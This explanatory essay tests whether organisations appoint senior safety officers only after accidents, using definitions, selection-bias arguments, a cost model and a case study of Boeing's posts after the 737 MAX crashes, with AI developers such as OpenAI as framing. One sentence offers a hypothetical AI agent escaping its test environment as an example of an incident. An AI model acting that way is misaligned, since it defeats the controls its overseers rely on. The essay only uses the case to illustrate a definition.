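# Do Organisations Create Safety Leadership Roles Only After Incidents?

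## What the claim says and how to test it

Airlines, oil companies, railways, space agencies and other organisations that run dangerous operations often employ a senior officer whose main job is safety, as do some companies that build artificial intelligence. Some of these posts were created after a disaster. Boeing, for example, appointed a chief aerospace safety officer after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed. Such cases contribute to a common belief that organisations appoint senior safety officers, or bring scattered units under one command, only after something has gone wrong.

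People make a similar claim about law. The Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) lists American examples. A court in effect outlawed hydraulic gold mining in 1884, when the damage to the Sacramento Valley was already plain. The Securities and Exchange Commission was created in 1934, five years after the stock market crash. Physicians had identified black lung in coal miners by the mid-19th century, but federal oversight of coal dust began in 1969. Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* (September 2026) quoted a blunter view, that until AI starts killing people "history would suggest we're not going to do anything". But these remarks concern laws, and a company can appoint a safety officer without waiting for one. The Los Angeles Times column also lists only rules that followed harm, so it doesn't show how many rules came before any harm.

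The answer matters most where harm is permanent. After a fire at a chemical plant, insurers can pay the victims and engineers can build the next plant differently. The October 2026 Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* points out that liability insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards, and that nobody can pay for a catastrophe on the largest scale. If reform happens only after an accident, it comes too late for harms of that kind.

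David Robinson made a similar argument about his own employer when he left OpenAI in October 2026. OpenAI is a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Robinson had overseen the safety reports for 12 of its launches. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he objected that the company fixes problems only when they emerge, while an irreversible loss of control over AI would do more harm than any single nuclear meltdown. He also said that "the time for trial and error is over", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is 'Broken'*.

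OpenAI has defended learning from experience. A statement of its safety philosophy, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, describes AI progress as a continuous series of systems, each a little more useful than the last. On that view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and treating today's systems as if they were the final one is needlessly cautious. Robinson and OpenAI disagree about whether the first really serious failure will leave anyone in a position to learn from it. The history of safety leadership roles cannot settle that disagreement, but it can show whether organisations are able to put someone in charge of safety before an accident forces them to, and under what conditions they do.

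### Terms

A safety leadership role is a senior post held by a named person whose main duty is preventing serious harm from the organisation's own activity. A post is senior if its holder reports to the chief executive, the board or a member of top management. A safety team counts only if someone at that level leads it full-time. A committee does not count, because its members usually have other jobs and share the responsibility. A safety policy does not count either, because it can exist for years without anyone being responsible for it. Nor does a safety spokesperson, whose duty is to explain the organisation's conduct to outsiders rather than to change it.

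"Main duty" is the hardest part of the definition to apply. OpenAI's head of safety reportedly left in July 2026, and the successor was to be an executive over both the research and safety teams, according to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026). Whether such a person holds a safety leadership role depends on how the job is divided between the two duties, which a job title rarely shows.

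The definition does not require the holder to have any power. Two posts with the same title can differ in their reporting line (the person or body to whom the holder answers) and in whether they carry stop authority, which is the power to halt an operation, launch or release without the consent of those who run it. Some posts are symbolic appointments, which signal concern to outsiders but do not change decisions. These still count when testing whether organisations create posts only after incidents. Otherwise, a defender of the claim could dismiss every post created before an incident as symbolic and accept every post created after one as real.

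An incident is an event in which the organisation's activity caused serious harm or went beyond its intended limits. An incident that caused physical harm is usually called an accident. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. When a valve on an oil platform sticks, the event is a near miss if the valve frees itself and an accident if an explosion follows.

The second half of the definition of an incident, about intended limits, matters mainly for AI, where other bodies define incidents differently. In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, uses "incident" only for actual harm and calls potential harm an "AI hazard". Its full definition of an incident, which beSpacific reproduces, covers injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights and of certain legal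 obligations, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI agent that escapes its test environment and damages nothing would therefore be a hazard under the OECD's definition and an incident under the broader one. The broader definition counts more events as incidents, which makes it easier to find one before any given appointment.

Unified command is an arrangement that puts separate units or agencies under one commander or one joint decision-making body. American emergency services use the phrase more narrowly. *Unified Command*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes an arrangement with no single commander, in which the agencies manage the emergency through objectives they approve jointly. Each agency keeps authority over its own staff and equipment, but all of them work to a single action plan. An agency therefore gives up only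 the right to plan alone under a joint body, whereas some agency has to give up control of its people under a single commander. The exact parallel to the claim about safety posts would be the claim that organisations unify command only after an incident, typically a failure of coordination.

### Three versions of the claim

The strict claim is that no organisation creates a safety leadership role until it has had an incident of its own. One well-documented exception is enough to refute it. The researcher has to show that the role existed and that no incident came before it. The second is much harder to show, because companies do not publish everything that goes wrong, and a firm that has drilled for fifty years has almost certainly hurt someone. Young organisations offer the clearest tests, since they have had little time for incidents.

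The wide claim is that no organisation creates such a role until some organisation has had a relevant incident. American nuclear power illustrates how this differs from the strict claim. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* recounts that the US nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, after the partial meltdown at a single plant, Three Mile Island, earlier that year. The institute is a joint body rather than a post. However, if a power company with no relevant incident of its own had appointed its first safety chief in 1980, that would have disproved the strict claim but not the wide one.

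Refuting the wide claim requires finding a post that an organisation created to prevent a harm nobody had yet suffered. Such a post would also refute the strict claim, because an organisation that acts before anyone has had an incident also acts before its own. But almost every danger has some precedent, and a defender of the wide claim can always stretch the word "relevant" to include it. The wide claim is therefore testable only if the researcher fixes in advance what counts as relevant, for instance the same kind of harm from the same kind of activity.

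The tendency claim is that an organisation is much more likely to create a safety leadership role soon after an incident than at other times. Single exceptions do not refute it. It is false if organisations create these roles at about the same rate in both periods, so testing it requires comparing the two rates. The strict claim does not imply the tendency claim. If every firm waited for its first accident and then took thirty years to appoint anyone, the strict claim would be true but the tendency claim would be false.

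"Soon" also needs a time limit. Suppose each firm has a 5% chance of an accident each year, independent of other years. The chance of at least one accident in ten years is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A researcher who counts any post created within ten years after an accident as a response to it would therefore count about 40% of posts as responses, even if firms had chosen the dates at random.

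### Four invented cases

Refilling an existing post counts neither for nor against any of the three claims about creation. For example, a ferry company has had a director of safety since 2005. The director retires, the post stays vacant for eighteen months, two ferries collide, and the company hires a successor, whom the press reports as a new safety chief. This is a refilling, though it may still reveal something about the company, which left the post vacant until the collision. If the company had abolished the post before hiring the successor, the appointment would count as a creation. News reports do confuse creation with refilling. The Hans India's *OpenAI Appoints Dylan Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness* describes OpenAI's post both as introduced in late 2025 and as one that an earlier holder had left in mid-2024.

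A chemical manufacturer's safety manager answers to the head of one plant. After a fire, the company gives the manager a seat on the board and responsibility for all its plants. The earlier post was not senior, so the company has created a safety leadership role after the fire. If the manager had already answered to the chief executive, the role would have existed before the fire, and the board seat would only have changed the reporting line.

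A test of the claim should use the date when an organisation decided to create the role, rather than the date when it announced it. For example, an airline's board might approve a new post of chief safety officer in March, and the airline might announce it in June, after one of its aircraft runs off a runway in May and several passengers are badly hurt. Anyone working from press releases would record an appointment after an accident, although the decision came first. If the airline had no earlier incident, this case refutes the strict claim. Board minutes, a budget line or a job advertisement from before May would show that the decision came first. The airline's own statement in June is weaker evidence, since a company under criticism has reason to say that it was already acting.

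A consumer group sues a maker of gas heaters over a design that it considers dangerous, although the heaters have injured no one. The company appoints a head of product safety as part of a settlement. The strict claim fails because the company had no incident. The wide claim survives if the lawsuit rested on earlier poisonings by another maker's heaters of the same design. The same question applies to a mandate, meaning a law, rule or binding code that requires an organisation to have a given post. A company with a clean record may be obeying a law that legislators passed after another organisation's disaster.

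The heater case also shows that the trigger for a reform can be separate from the harm. Pike (2025), in *What Will Be AI's Challenger Disaster*, recalls that Congress formed the agency that became the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in response to a book rather than any single crash. But cars had been killing people for decades, so the example shows only that reform can happen without a new accident, not that it can happen without any accidents at all.

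### Why a list of posts proves little

People usually argue for the claim by listing companies that appointed a safety chief after a disaster. Such a list leaves out posts that organisations created in years without an incident, which don't make the news, and accidents that led to no post. It also leaves out companies that an accident bankrupted, because they made no later appointments.

Social scientists call this mistake selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases because they show the outcome being explained. Williams, in *Selecting on the Dependent Variable*, gives the example of people who live to 100 and regularly take vitamins. A sample of such people does not show that vitamins lengthen life, because it leaves out everyone who died younger.

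Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how badly the mistake can mislead researchers. Scholars who wanted to explain rapid economic growth had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled labour, and many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries alone, more repressive countries tended to grow faster, and differences in repression statistically accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the developing world, slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones. Repression accounted for only 7% of the variation there, and the slope was slightly negative.

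The countries behind the East Asian result were chosen by region rather than for their growth. But growth in that region happened to be unusually high, at 5.2% a year against 2.2% in Latin America, so choosing by region amounted to choosing by outcome. A study of safety posts confined to airlines could go wrong in the same way, because an airline accident is hard to hide and brings heavy pressure to respond.

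A pattern in hand-picked cases may hold everywhere, but Geddes's point was that one cannot assume it does. She did not claim to have disproved the theory about labour. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, explains that the charge of selection bias also has limits, because disputes about it often depend on which frame of comparison is right. A set of companies that all had accidents is a sensible frame for asking why some then gave their new safety chiefs real power and others did not, but it is the wrong frame for asking whether companies create such posts only after accidents.

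Suppose that in a full count of 1,000 firms, 50 have an accident in a given year, and 20 of those 50 then create a safety leadership role. Of the other 950, 19 create one. The rate is 40% for firms with an accident and 2% for firms without, so firms with an accident are twenty times as likely to create the role. Yet only 20 of the 39 new roles, or 51%, followed an accident. In this example, the tendency claim is true, but the strict claim is false if at least one of the 19 firms had no incident in earlier years either.

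The share of posts that follow accidents depends on how common accidents are as well as on how firms react to them. Someone who starts with famous accidents and looks for later appointments will find the 20 posts that followed an accident but miss the other 19, and may wrongly conclude that every post needs an accident. Surveying all 39 posts would show that barely half followed an accident, which may lead to the mistaken conclusion that accidents hardly matter. Two variations on the example, also invented, show how the share depends on both factors.

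| | Posts among firms with an accident | Posts among firms without | Share of new posts that followed an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 of 50 (40%) | 19 of 950 (2%) | 20 of 39 (51%) |
| Accidents are rarer | 4 of 10 (40%) | 20 of 990 (2%) | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Accidents are common and change little | 20 of 500 (4%) | 19 of 500 (3.8%) | 20 of 39 (51%) |

When accidents are rarer, only a sixth of new posts follow one, even though firms react to accidents exactly as before. When accidents are common, the list of 39 posts looks identical to the original, with the same 51% following an accident, although an accident now makes almost no difference to what a firm does. Nobody could distinguish this case from the original by looking only at the posts.

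### "After" and "because of"

The tendency claim is about timing, so it can be true even if accidents don't cause firms to create safety posts. In another invented example, 100 of the 1,000 firms are large and 900 are small. Large firms run more operations, so 40 of them have an accident in the year, against 10 of the small ones. Large firms also have more senior posts of every kind, and 40% of them create a safety post that year whether or not they have had an accident. Small firms create none. Because of firm size alone, 16 of the 50 firms with accidents create a post (32%), compared with 24 of the 950 without (2.5%).

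A firm created a post because of an accident if, without the accident, it would not have created the post, or not at that time. Nobody can observe what the firm would have done without the accident, so researchers estimate it from comparable firms. In the original example, if the 50 firms with accidents were otherwise like the rest, about 2% of them, or one firm, would have created a post anyway. Accidents would then account for 19 of the 20 posts. If the firms differed in other ways, this estimate could be wrong.

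Close study of a few organisations can support conclusions about cause, but how well it does so depends heavily on which organisations the researcher picks. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) tested different rules for choosing cases on simulated data and found that some lead to valid conclusions much more reliably than others. For safety posts, a useful comparison is between a company that had an accident and a rival that did not, where both are of similar size, in the same trade and under the same regulator. If both appoint a safety chief within the year, the cause may be a new law, pressure from an insurer, or the rival's alarm at the accident. In the last case the accident did cause both appointments, but a simple comparison would miss it.

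## Why accidents lead to new safety posts

The usual explanation is that accidents change how organisations make decisions. In ordinary years, a safety post costs money and produces nothing anyone can see, and managers look for new remedies mainly when results disappoint them. An accident prompts them to look, and for a while people who rarely think about safety pay attention to it. Outsiders then expect a visible response, and a named officer is quick to appoint and easy to announce.

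Each of these premises has some support but is open to objection. A simpler explanation needs none of them. An organisation that only weighs costs against benefits may judge that a safety post isn't worth its salary until it learns from an accident that its operations are more dangerous than it had thought.

### Costs that show and benefits that do not

A safety officer's salary appears in the accounts every year, but the fires the officer prevents do not, because nobody can tell a prevented fire from one that was never going to start. A chief executive who cuts the post can therefore show how much money it saved, but one who creates it has no result to show.

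Some of the best evidence for this premise comes from elections rather than companies. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with votes in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, across nearly all 3,141 counties. They tested whether the president's party did better in a county when the government had spent more there in the previous three years. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings between elections.

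Disaster relief spending won votes for the president's party. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, and each extra vote cost roughly $27,000. Voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, not shared benefits such as debris removal. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on votes.

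Yet preparedness appeared to work. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on it prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The range calculated from their standard error for the first figure is wide, about $1.60 to $13, but even its low end exceeds the dollar spent. The government nevertheless spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

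Healy and Malhotra based their conclusion that voters care only about disaster relief on votes, but voters cannot reward prevention spending they have never heard of. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) therefore asked people directly. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who were seeking re-election. Governors gained 3.3 times as much support from raising prevention spending as from raising relief spending, even though respondents were told that higher taxes and cuts elsewhere had paid for the increase.

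The survey's imaginary governors are an easy test because respondents can see both kinds of spending equally well. Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes and found that voters had approved 82% of state referendums on disaster prevention, compared with 75% of similar referendums in general. However, only 11 referendums were on disaster prevention, and some of those followed a disaster. The two studies are compatible if people want prevention but rarely notice who provides it. In that case, publicity might solve part of the problem without an accident. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says a backlash is unlikely if officials explain what the money is for and do not waste it.

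Information may not be enough, though. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model of elections in which politicians know their own motives and voters do not. Fully rational voters in the model know that incumbents spend too little on prevention, but re-elect them anyway and would punish one who spent more. One possible explanation is that a voter who cannot tell whether a flood barrier serves the public or the politician's friends may see an expensive one as a sign of bad motives. Respondents in the survey by Gilens and colleagues did not seem very worried about this, rating the risk of corruption as only a fair-to-good reason for preferring relief.

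Company boards are better placed than voters to see the benefits of preventing accidents. They can ask a safety officer what changed last year, and an insurer may charge less for a safer plant, so some of the benefit shows up in the accounts. Companies should therefore be most likely to wait for an accident before creating a safety post where owners are scattered and accidents are too rare for insurers to price well.

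### Searching only when results fall short

Richard Cyert and James March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that managers look for new methods mainly when performance falls below a target, rather than constantly searching for the best way to run a company. Managers base these targets on past results and on the results of similar firms. When they do search, they start near where the problem appeared and with options close to what they already do, and they stop when they find one that is good enough.

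A company that aims to have no serious accidents meets its target in every year without one, so its managers have no reason to look for safety improvements until an accident happens. The theory therefore explains why the search starts after an accident, but not why it should lead to a new senior post. If a pipe breaks, for example, managers who look for a solution close to the symptom will replace the pipe rather than create a post.

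Wood, Koutelos and colleagues (2022) use the same example in *Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents* to distinguish fixing the pipe ("single-loop" learning) from asking which policies led to the break, such as cuts to maintenance ("double-loop" learning). Creating a senior safety post is closer to double-loop learning, because it changes who is responsible for such policies. Wood and colleagues found that most of the lessons in chemical accident databases are single-loop. They also list four major accidents between 2013 and 2020 in which companies had failed to apply lessons from published reports. Before the 2013 explosion at West Fertilizer in Texas, for instance, reports had already described the danger of contaminated ammonium nitrate. An accident can therefore start a search for remedies without producing a lasting one, let alone a senior safety post.

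### Near misses that count as successes

In principle, managers can act before an accident, since a near miss can expose the same weakness without the damage. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested whether people use this information. In the first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Ratings for the success and the near miss were similar, and both differed significantly from ratings for the failure, even though chance had helped to separate the near miss from the failure.

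A second set of studies tested how information about near misses affects decisions. In one experiment, described in Dillon and Tinsley's online supplement, everyone saw the same data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. Another version was a game with payoffs in which students planned daily operations and could look up estimates of wheel damage. In these studies, information about near misses led people to choose riskier options. They felt safer, although they did not necessarily believe that failure had become less likely.

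These were individuals responding to invented situations, whereas a board has more time and can take advice. But large organisations can make the same mistake. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that foam debris had struck the space shuttle on at least seven launches before a foam strike led to the loss of Columbia, and that luck had prevented a disaster each time.

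People sometimes treat near misses as warnings. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reports that people become complacent and take more risk when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but act with more care when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. Leaders can influence which view prevails. BYU News reports that NASA catalogued near misses better and used them more when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of its projects. An organisation without a safety chief may therefore lack the person most likely to treat a near miss as a reason to appoint one.

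### A short period of attention

Political scientists have a theory about why accidents lead to reform even when nobody learns anything new from them. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), observed that experts often develop proposals long before politicians want them. A proposal succeeds when its supporters can present it as a solution to a problem that politicians have started to care about. Kingdon called this opportunity a policy window, and it soon closes. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), studied focusing events, which open these windows. They are sudden, rare and harmful, and officials and the public learn about them at the same time. In a company, a safety manager who had proposed a senior safety post for years might get it approved in the month after an explosion.

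California's 2006 vote to fund flood control fits this theory well. Healy and Malhotra recount that in January 2005 experts were calling the levees in the state's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb". Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August, and the next year 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, after a campaign that cited Katrina on the ballot paper. The flood in Louisiana gave engineers little new information about California's levees, so attention explains the vote better than learning does.

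Most disasters don't seem to open a policy window, which is a problem for the theory. Healy and Malhotra found that relief spending rose with the damage a county had suffered, but preparedness spending did not rise significantly. They suggest that only exceptionally prominent disasters, such as Katrina, change policy on prevention. Researchers can also easily select on the dependent variable, by finding a reform and calling whatever came before it the focusing event.

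Public attention can also fade within a couple of years. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, and some people may have thought the repairs were being dealt with, but the fall is probably too large for the wording alone to explain.

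If the window is short, organisations have to act before they know exactly what went wrong. *The gift of failure* (Carroll and Fahlbruch, 2011) cites a hospital where separate groups had chosen their remedies before the official investigation of a serious incident began. It also cites research on several industries in which investigations of major accidents took years to change laws and regulations. A company that appoints a safety chief within weeks of an accident is therefore probably not acting on the findings of a full investigation. The appointment may still be right if the company's own staff already knew what was wrong.

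### The demand for a visible response

In a 1977 article on formal structure as "myth and ceremony", John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt offices and procedures because outsiders expect them. A hospital or school that lacks the usual departments looks badly run, even if it does good work. An organisation that creates a department to satisfy outsiders may then give it little influence over the work it is supposed to govern.

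After an accident, regulators, customers and journalists ask who is responsible for safety. A company can answer by appointing someone much sooner than it can redesign a plant. Unlike the other theories, this one explains why companies respond by creating a post rather than making some other change. It also suggests that some of these posts will be symbolic.

But outsiders' expectations also depend on what similar organisations do. If every large airline has a safety chief, an airline without one looks careless even if it has never had a crash, and it may create the post to look normal. The theory therefore predicts that some organisations will create safety posts without having had an accident themselves. Outside pressure can also lead to more than an empty gesture. Carroll and Fahlbruch note that senior managers sometimes need pressure from regulators and policymakers before they will change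 anything. Whether a post is symbolic depends on what its holder can do, and the reason for creating the post does not determine that.

### Learning alone can produce the pattern

All these explanations assume some weakness, such as inattention or concern for appearances. But organisations without any such weakness might also create safety posts only after accidents. An example is a hypothetical company that runs a new kind of plant and wants only to minimise its total expected costs.

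An accident at the plant would cost the company $500 million. A senior safety officer, with staff, would cost $2 million a year and reduce the rate of accidents by 20%. The yearly benefit of the post is then:

expected accidents per year × 20% × $500 million

The post is worth having if this comes to more than $2 million, which means more than one expected accident every 50 years. The company doesn't know its accident rate. Its best estimate at the start is 0.01 a year, or one accident a century, but it thinks there is an even chance that the true rate is below one accident in about 220 years, and a 10% chance that it is above one in 37.

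A gamma distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate, can represent these beliefs. Here it has a shape of 0.5 and a rate of 50 years, as if the company had already watched the plant for 50 years and seen half an accident. Dividing 0.5 by 50 gives the estimate of 0.01. To update the estimate, the company adds each real accident to the 0.5 and each year of operation to the 50.

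| What the company has seen | Expected accidents per year | Yearly benefit of the post | Is it worth $2m a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 ÷ 50 = 0.010 | $1.0m | No |
| Ten quiet years | 0.5 ÷ 60 = 0.0083 | $0.83m | No |
| Ten years with one accident | 1.5 ÷ 60 = 0.025 | $2.5m | Yes |
| The same, then 15 quiet years | 1.5 ÷ 75 = 0.020 | $2.0m | Only just |

At the start, the post would cost twice as much as it would save. Ten years without an accident are mild evidence that the plant is safe, so the estimated benefit falls to $0.83 million a year. If the plant has one accident in those ten years, the estimated risk is three times as high as it would have been without one, because the company has so little other experience to judge from. The estimated benefit is then $2.5 million a year, which is more than the post costs, so the company creates it.

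Among 1,000 such companies whose true accident rates vary as the distribution describes, about 87 would have at least one accident in the first ten years, and each would then create a post. The other 913 would have no accident and create no post. The strict claim would be true of all 1,000, even though none of them had been careless, forgetful or worried about its reputation.

The same reasoning can later justify abolishing the post. After 15 more quiet years the benefit falls to $2 million, and after that the post costs more than it saves. This calculation treats quiet years with a safety officer the same as quiet years without one. But if the officer makes accidents less likely, a quiet year is weaker evidence that the plant itself is safe. A company that allows for this would keep the post for almost 19 years instead of 15.

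If an accident would cost more than $1 billion, the post is worth having from the start. Companies with the most to lose should therefore be exceptions to the strict claim, provided that they know how much they could lose. For a company that first considers creating the post after ten years without an accident, the threshold rises to $1.2 billion, because its estimate of the accident rate has fallen.

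Near misses can also justify a post. If the company knows that its kind of plant has nine near misses for every accident, three near misses in ten years without an accident would raise the post's estimated benefit to about $2.3 million, which is enough to justify it. A company that counted those near misses as successes would see ten quiet years and put the benefit at $0.83 million. If people treat near misses this way, as Dillon and Tinsley found, organisations will sometimes wait for an accident when the evidence already justifies a post.

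Learning and attention predict different responses to accidents, so evidence could help to tell them apart. If two companies have identical leaks but only one leak makes the front pages, learning predicts the same response from both, while attention predicts a stronger response from the company in the news. Learning also predicts that a long safe record will weaken the effect of one accident. In the model, a company that has its first accident after 40 years without one would put the benefit at about $1.7 million and would not create the post. If companies with long safe records appoint safety chiefs after a single accident as readily as new companies do, learning of this kind cannot be the whole explanation.

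### What the model leaves out

The company in the model pays for the whole loss, but real companies often don't. Take a company worth $300 million whose plant could do $2 billion of damage, mostly to its neighbours. If the company fails, its owners lose at most $300 million. A safety post that costs $2 million a year is worth having for society as a whole if an accident is likely at least once in 200 years, but it is worth having for the owners only if one is likely at least once in 30 years. At the model's starting estimate of once in 100 years, the owners would rationally refuse a post that saves society twice what it costs.

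Managers may bear even less of the loss than owners do. At the same starting estimate, a chief executive who expects to stay for five years has slightly less than a 5% chance of facing an accident in that time. But the cost of the safety post reduces profits in all five years, and the chief executive's bonus may depend on them. An accident can change this calculation without changing anyone's estimate of the risk, for example if the board starts to dismiss executives over safety failures. A mandate or a change in liability law can have the same effect.

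The model also depends on the company surviving its first accident and being able to learn from it. If the first accident destroys the company or is an irreversible catastrophe, the company can never reach the third row of the table, where the post becomes worth having. In these cases, every company still operating has seen only quiet years, so its estimate of the danger keeps falling.

For harms like these, the decision depends on an estimate made in advance. If the loss would be $100 billion, the same post is worth having when the yearly chance of an accident is above 1 in 10,000. Near misses and accidents elsewhere may help the company judge whether the chance is that high, but its own accident-free record is almost useless. A company with a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000 would go ten years without an accident 99.8% of the time, and one with a chance of 1 in 20,000 would do so 99.95% of the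 time.

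## Safety posts created after accidents at Boeing, BP and Amtrak

Boeing, BP and Amtrak, the national passenger railway of the United States, each put a senior executive in charge of safety across the whole company within a year of a fatal accident. These cases support the tendency claim less clearly than they appear to, because Boeing and BP already had executives responsible for safety, and in all three cases something besides the latest accident could explain the timing.

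### Boeing before the crashes

In 2009 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air safety regulator, asked manufacturers whether it should require them to have safety management systems. These are company-wide procedures for finding hazards, judging how serious they are and checking that the remedies work. Boeing praised the idea but wanted it to stay voluntary, and expected the benefits for its own safety to be "small". An expert panel that Congress later set up describes this exchange in the FAA report *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

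Boeing's airliner division committed to such a system six years later to settle a dispute with its regulator. The FAA's *Settlement Agreement* (2015) resolved 13 enforcement cases, most of which involved apparent failures to correct known problems. The cases came from FAA surveillance of the division's production, not from a crash. The division paid $12 million and would owe up to $24 million more if it broke its promises, which included naming the executives responsible for compliance.

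The division also had a vice president of safety, security and compliance, Beth Pasztor. If she reported to the division's head, who belonged to Boeing's top management, and if safety was the largest of her three duties, then Boeing had a safety leadership role before either 737 MAX crash. In that case, the crashes led Boeing to extend an existing role to the whole company.

### Two crashes and two appointments

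The first 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and the second in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS had pushed the aircraft's nose down. After the first crash, Boeing proposed changes to the software, according to the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, a settlement the company later signed. Boeing worked on the part that had failed but did not yet review how it designed aircraft.

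US authorities grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, and in April 2019 Boeing formed a committee of directors to examine how the company designed and developed its airliners. On 25 September, Boeing (2019) published the committee's recommendations, which included a new organisation for product and services safety. Five days later, Boeing (2019) announced that it was setting up the organisation under Pasztor. That was 204 days after the second crash and eleven months after the first.

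Pasztor reported to both the chief engineer and a new safety committee of the board. She took over the previously scattered teams that investigated accidents and reviewed safety problems. She also took over the employees who approve designs and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf, an arrangement that lets Boeing certify much of its own work. Her organisation was to investigate complaints that managers had unduly pressured these or other employees.

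There is good evidence that the crashes caused this step, since Boeing formed the committee in response to them and created the new organisation on the committee's recommendation. However, Boeing also had reason to expect legal trouble. The Justice Department later counted the safety organisation in the company's favour as one of its remedies, and cited the state of Boeing's improvements to its compliance programme as one reason for not imposing an outside monitor. A company under criminal investigation might create a safety post partly to earn such credit. The crashes would still be the cause, but some of the pressure to act would have come from prosecutors.

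The cause of the second appointment is less clear. On 13 January 2021 Boeing made Michael Delaney its first chief aerospace safety officer. Bloomberg News' *Boeing Creates Chief Safety Officer Job in Wake of Max Crashes* (2021) noted that less than a week earlier the company had agreed to strengthen its internal safety oversight as part of a $2.5 billion settlement with the Justice Department.

The settlement was mainly about fraud, so it is a poor explanation for Delaney's post. Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States after two of its pilots deceived the FAA about MCAS. About 70% of the money was compensation for airlines. The agreement required Boeing to have a programme to prevent further violations of fraud laws, with at least one senior executive in charge, but that executive's job is different from Delaney's. It treated the creation of the 2019 safety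 organisation as a step Boeing had already taken. The Justice Department (2024) cited a weak compliance and ethics programme as its reason for considering Boeing in breach of the agreement. Only a later agreement with the department required Boeing to integrate that programme with its safety and quality work.

Other events came shortly before Delaney's appointment. The United States had let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020. According to Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2022), the FAA formally accepted the airliner division's safety management system in December. That month Congress also passed a law ordering the FAA to make such systems compulsory for manufacturers. Boeing also needed someone to run its own system, which it had announced in 2019 it would extend to the whole company.

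Delaney's post was therefore probably the next stage of a programme that began after the crashes. Boeing is unlikely to have designed the post in the six days after the settlement, although the negotiations may have hurried the decision. Boeing created the post 22 months after the second crash, so it would count as a response to the crashes under a two-year limit but not under a one-year limit.

### The door plug

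Delaney joined Boeing's executive council. He reported to the chief engineer and was accountable to the board's safety committee, while Pasztor continued to lead her organisation under him. His office was separate from daily business, and FAA staff and the heads of all the business units attended weekly reviews of safety reports. The chief executive kept final authority over safety. Neither Boeing's report nor the news coverage of his appointment mentions any power for Delaney to stop production or hold back a delivery.

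Delaney had run engineering for the airliner division from 2010 to 2016, during much of the 737 MAX's development. He knew the aircraft well, but had also been one of the managers whose methods the new safety organisation was meant to improve. His job also covered more than accidents. O'Connor reported in *Boeing Names First Chief Aerospace Safety Officer* that the programme Delaney took over included a campaign on the health risks of flying during the Covid-19 pandemic.

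On 5 January 2024, almost three years after his appointment, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at 16,000 feet. Eight people suffered minor injuries, and US senator Grassley (2024) warned in a letter to the company that the result might have been catastrophic at cruising altitude. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel so that others could repair nearby rivets, then closed it without refitting the bolts that held it in place.

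Factory work that has to be redone after later steps are complete is more likely to introduce defects. Between 2021 and 2023, according to the legal news site JD Supra, Boeing had concluded in several risk assessments under its new safety system that such work could lead it to deliver an aircraft that was unfit to fly. But it paid too little attention in the assessments to ways of reducing such work, and the hazard remained.

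The expert panel's report, completed in February 2024, helps to explain why this might happen. The panel began work ten months before the door plug failed, so the accident did not prompt its inquiry, though it may have influenced its conclusions. The panel conducted more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees and read over 4,000 pages of company documents. Many Boeing employees did not know what the safety management system was for, and some doubted it would last. Boeing also kept using its older safety procedures alongside the new ones, and neither staff nor the panel could always tell them apart.

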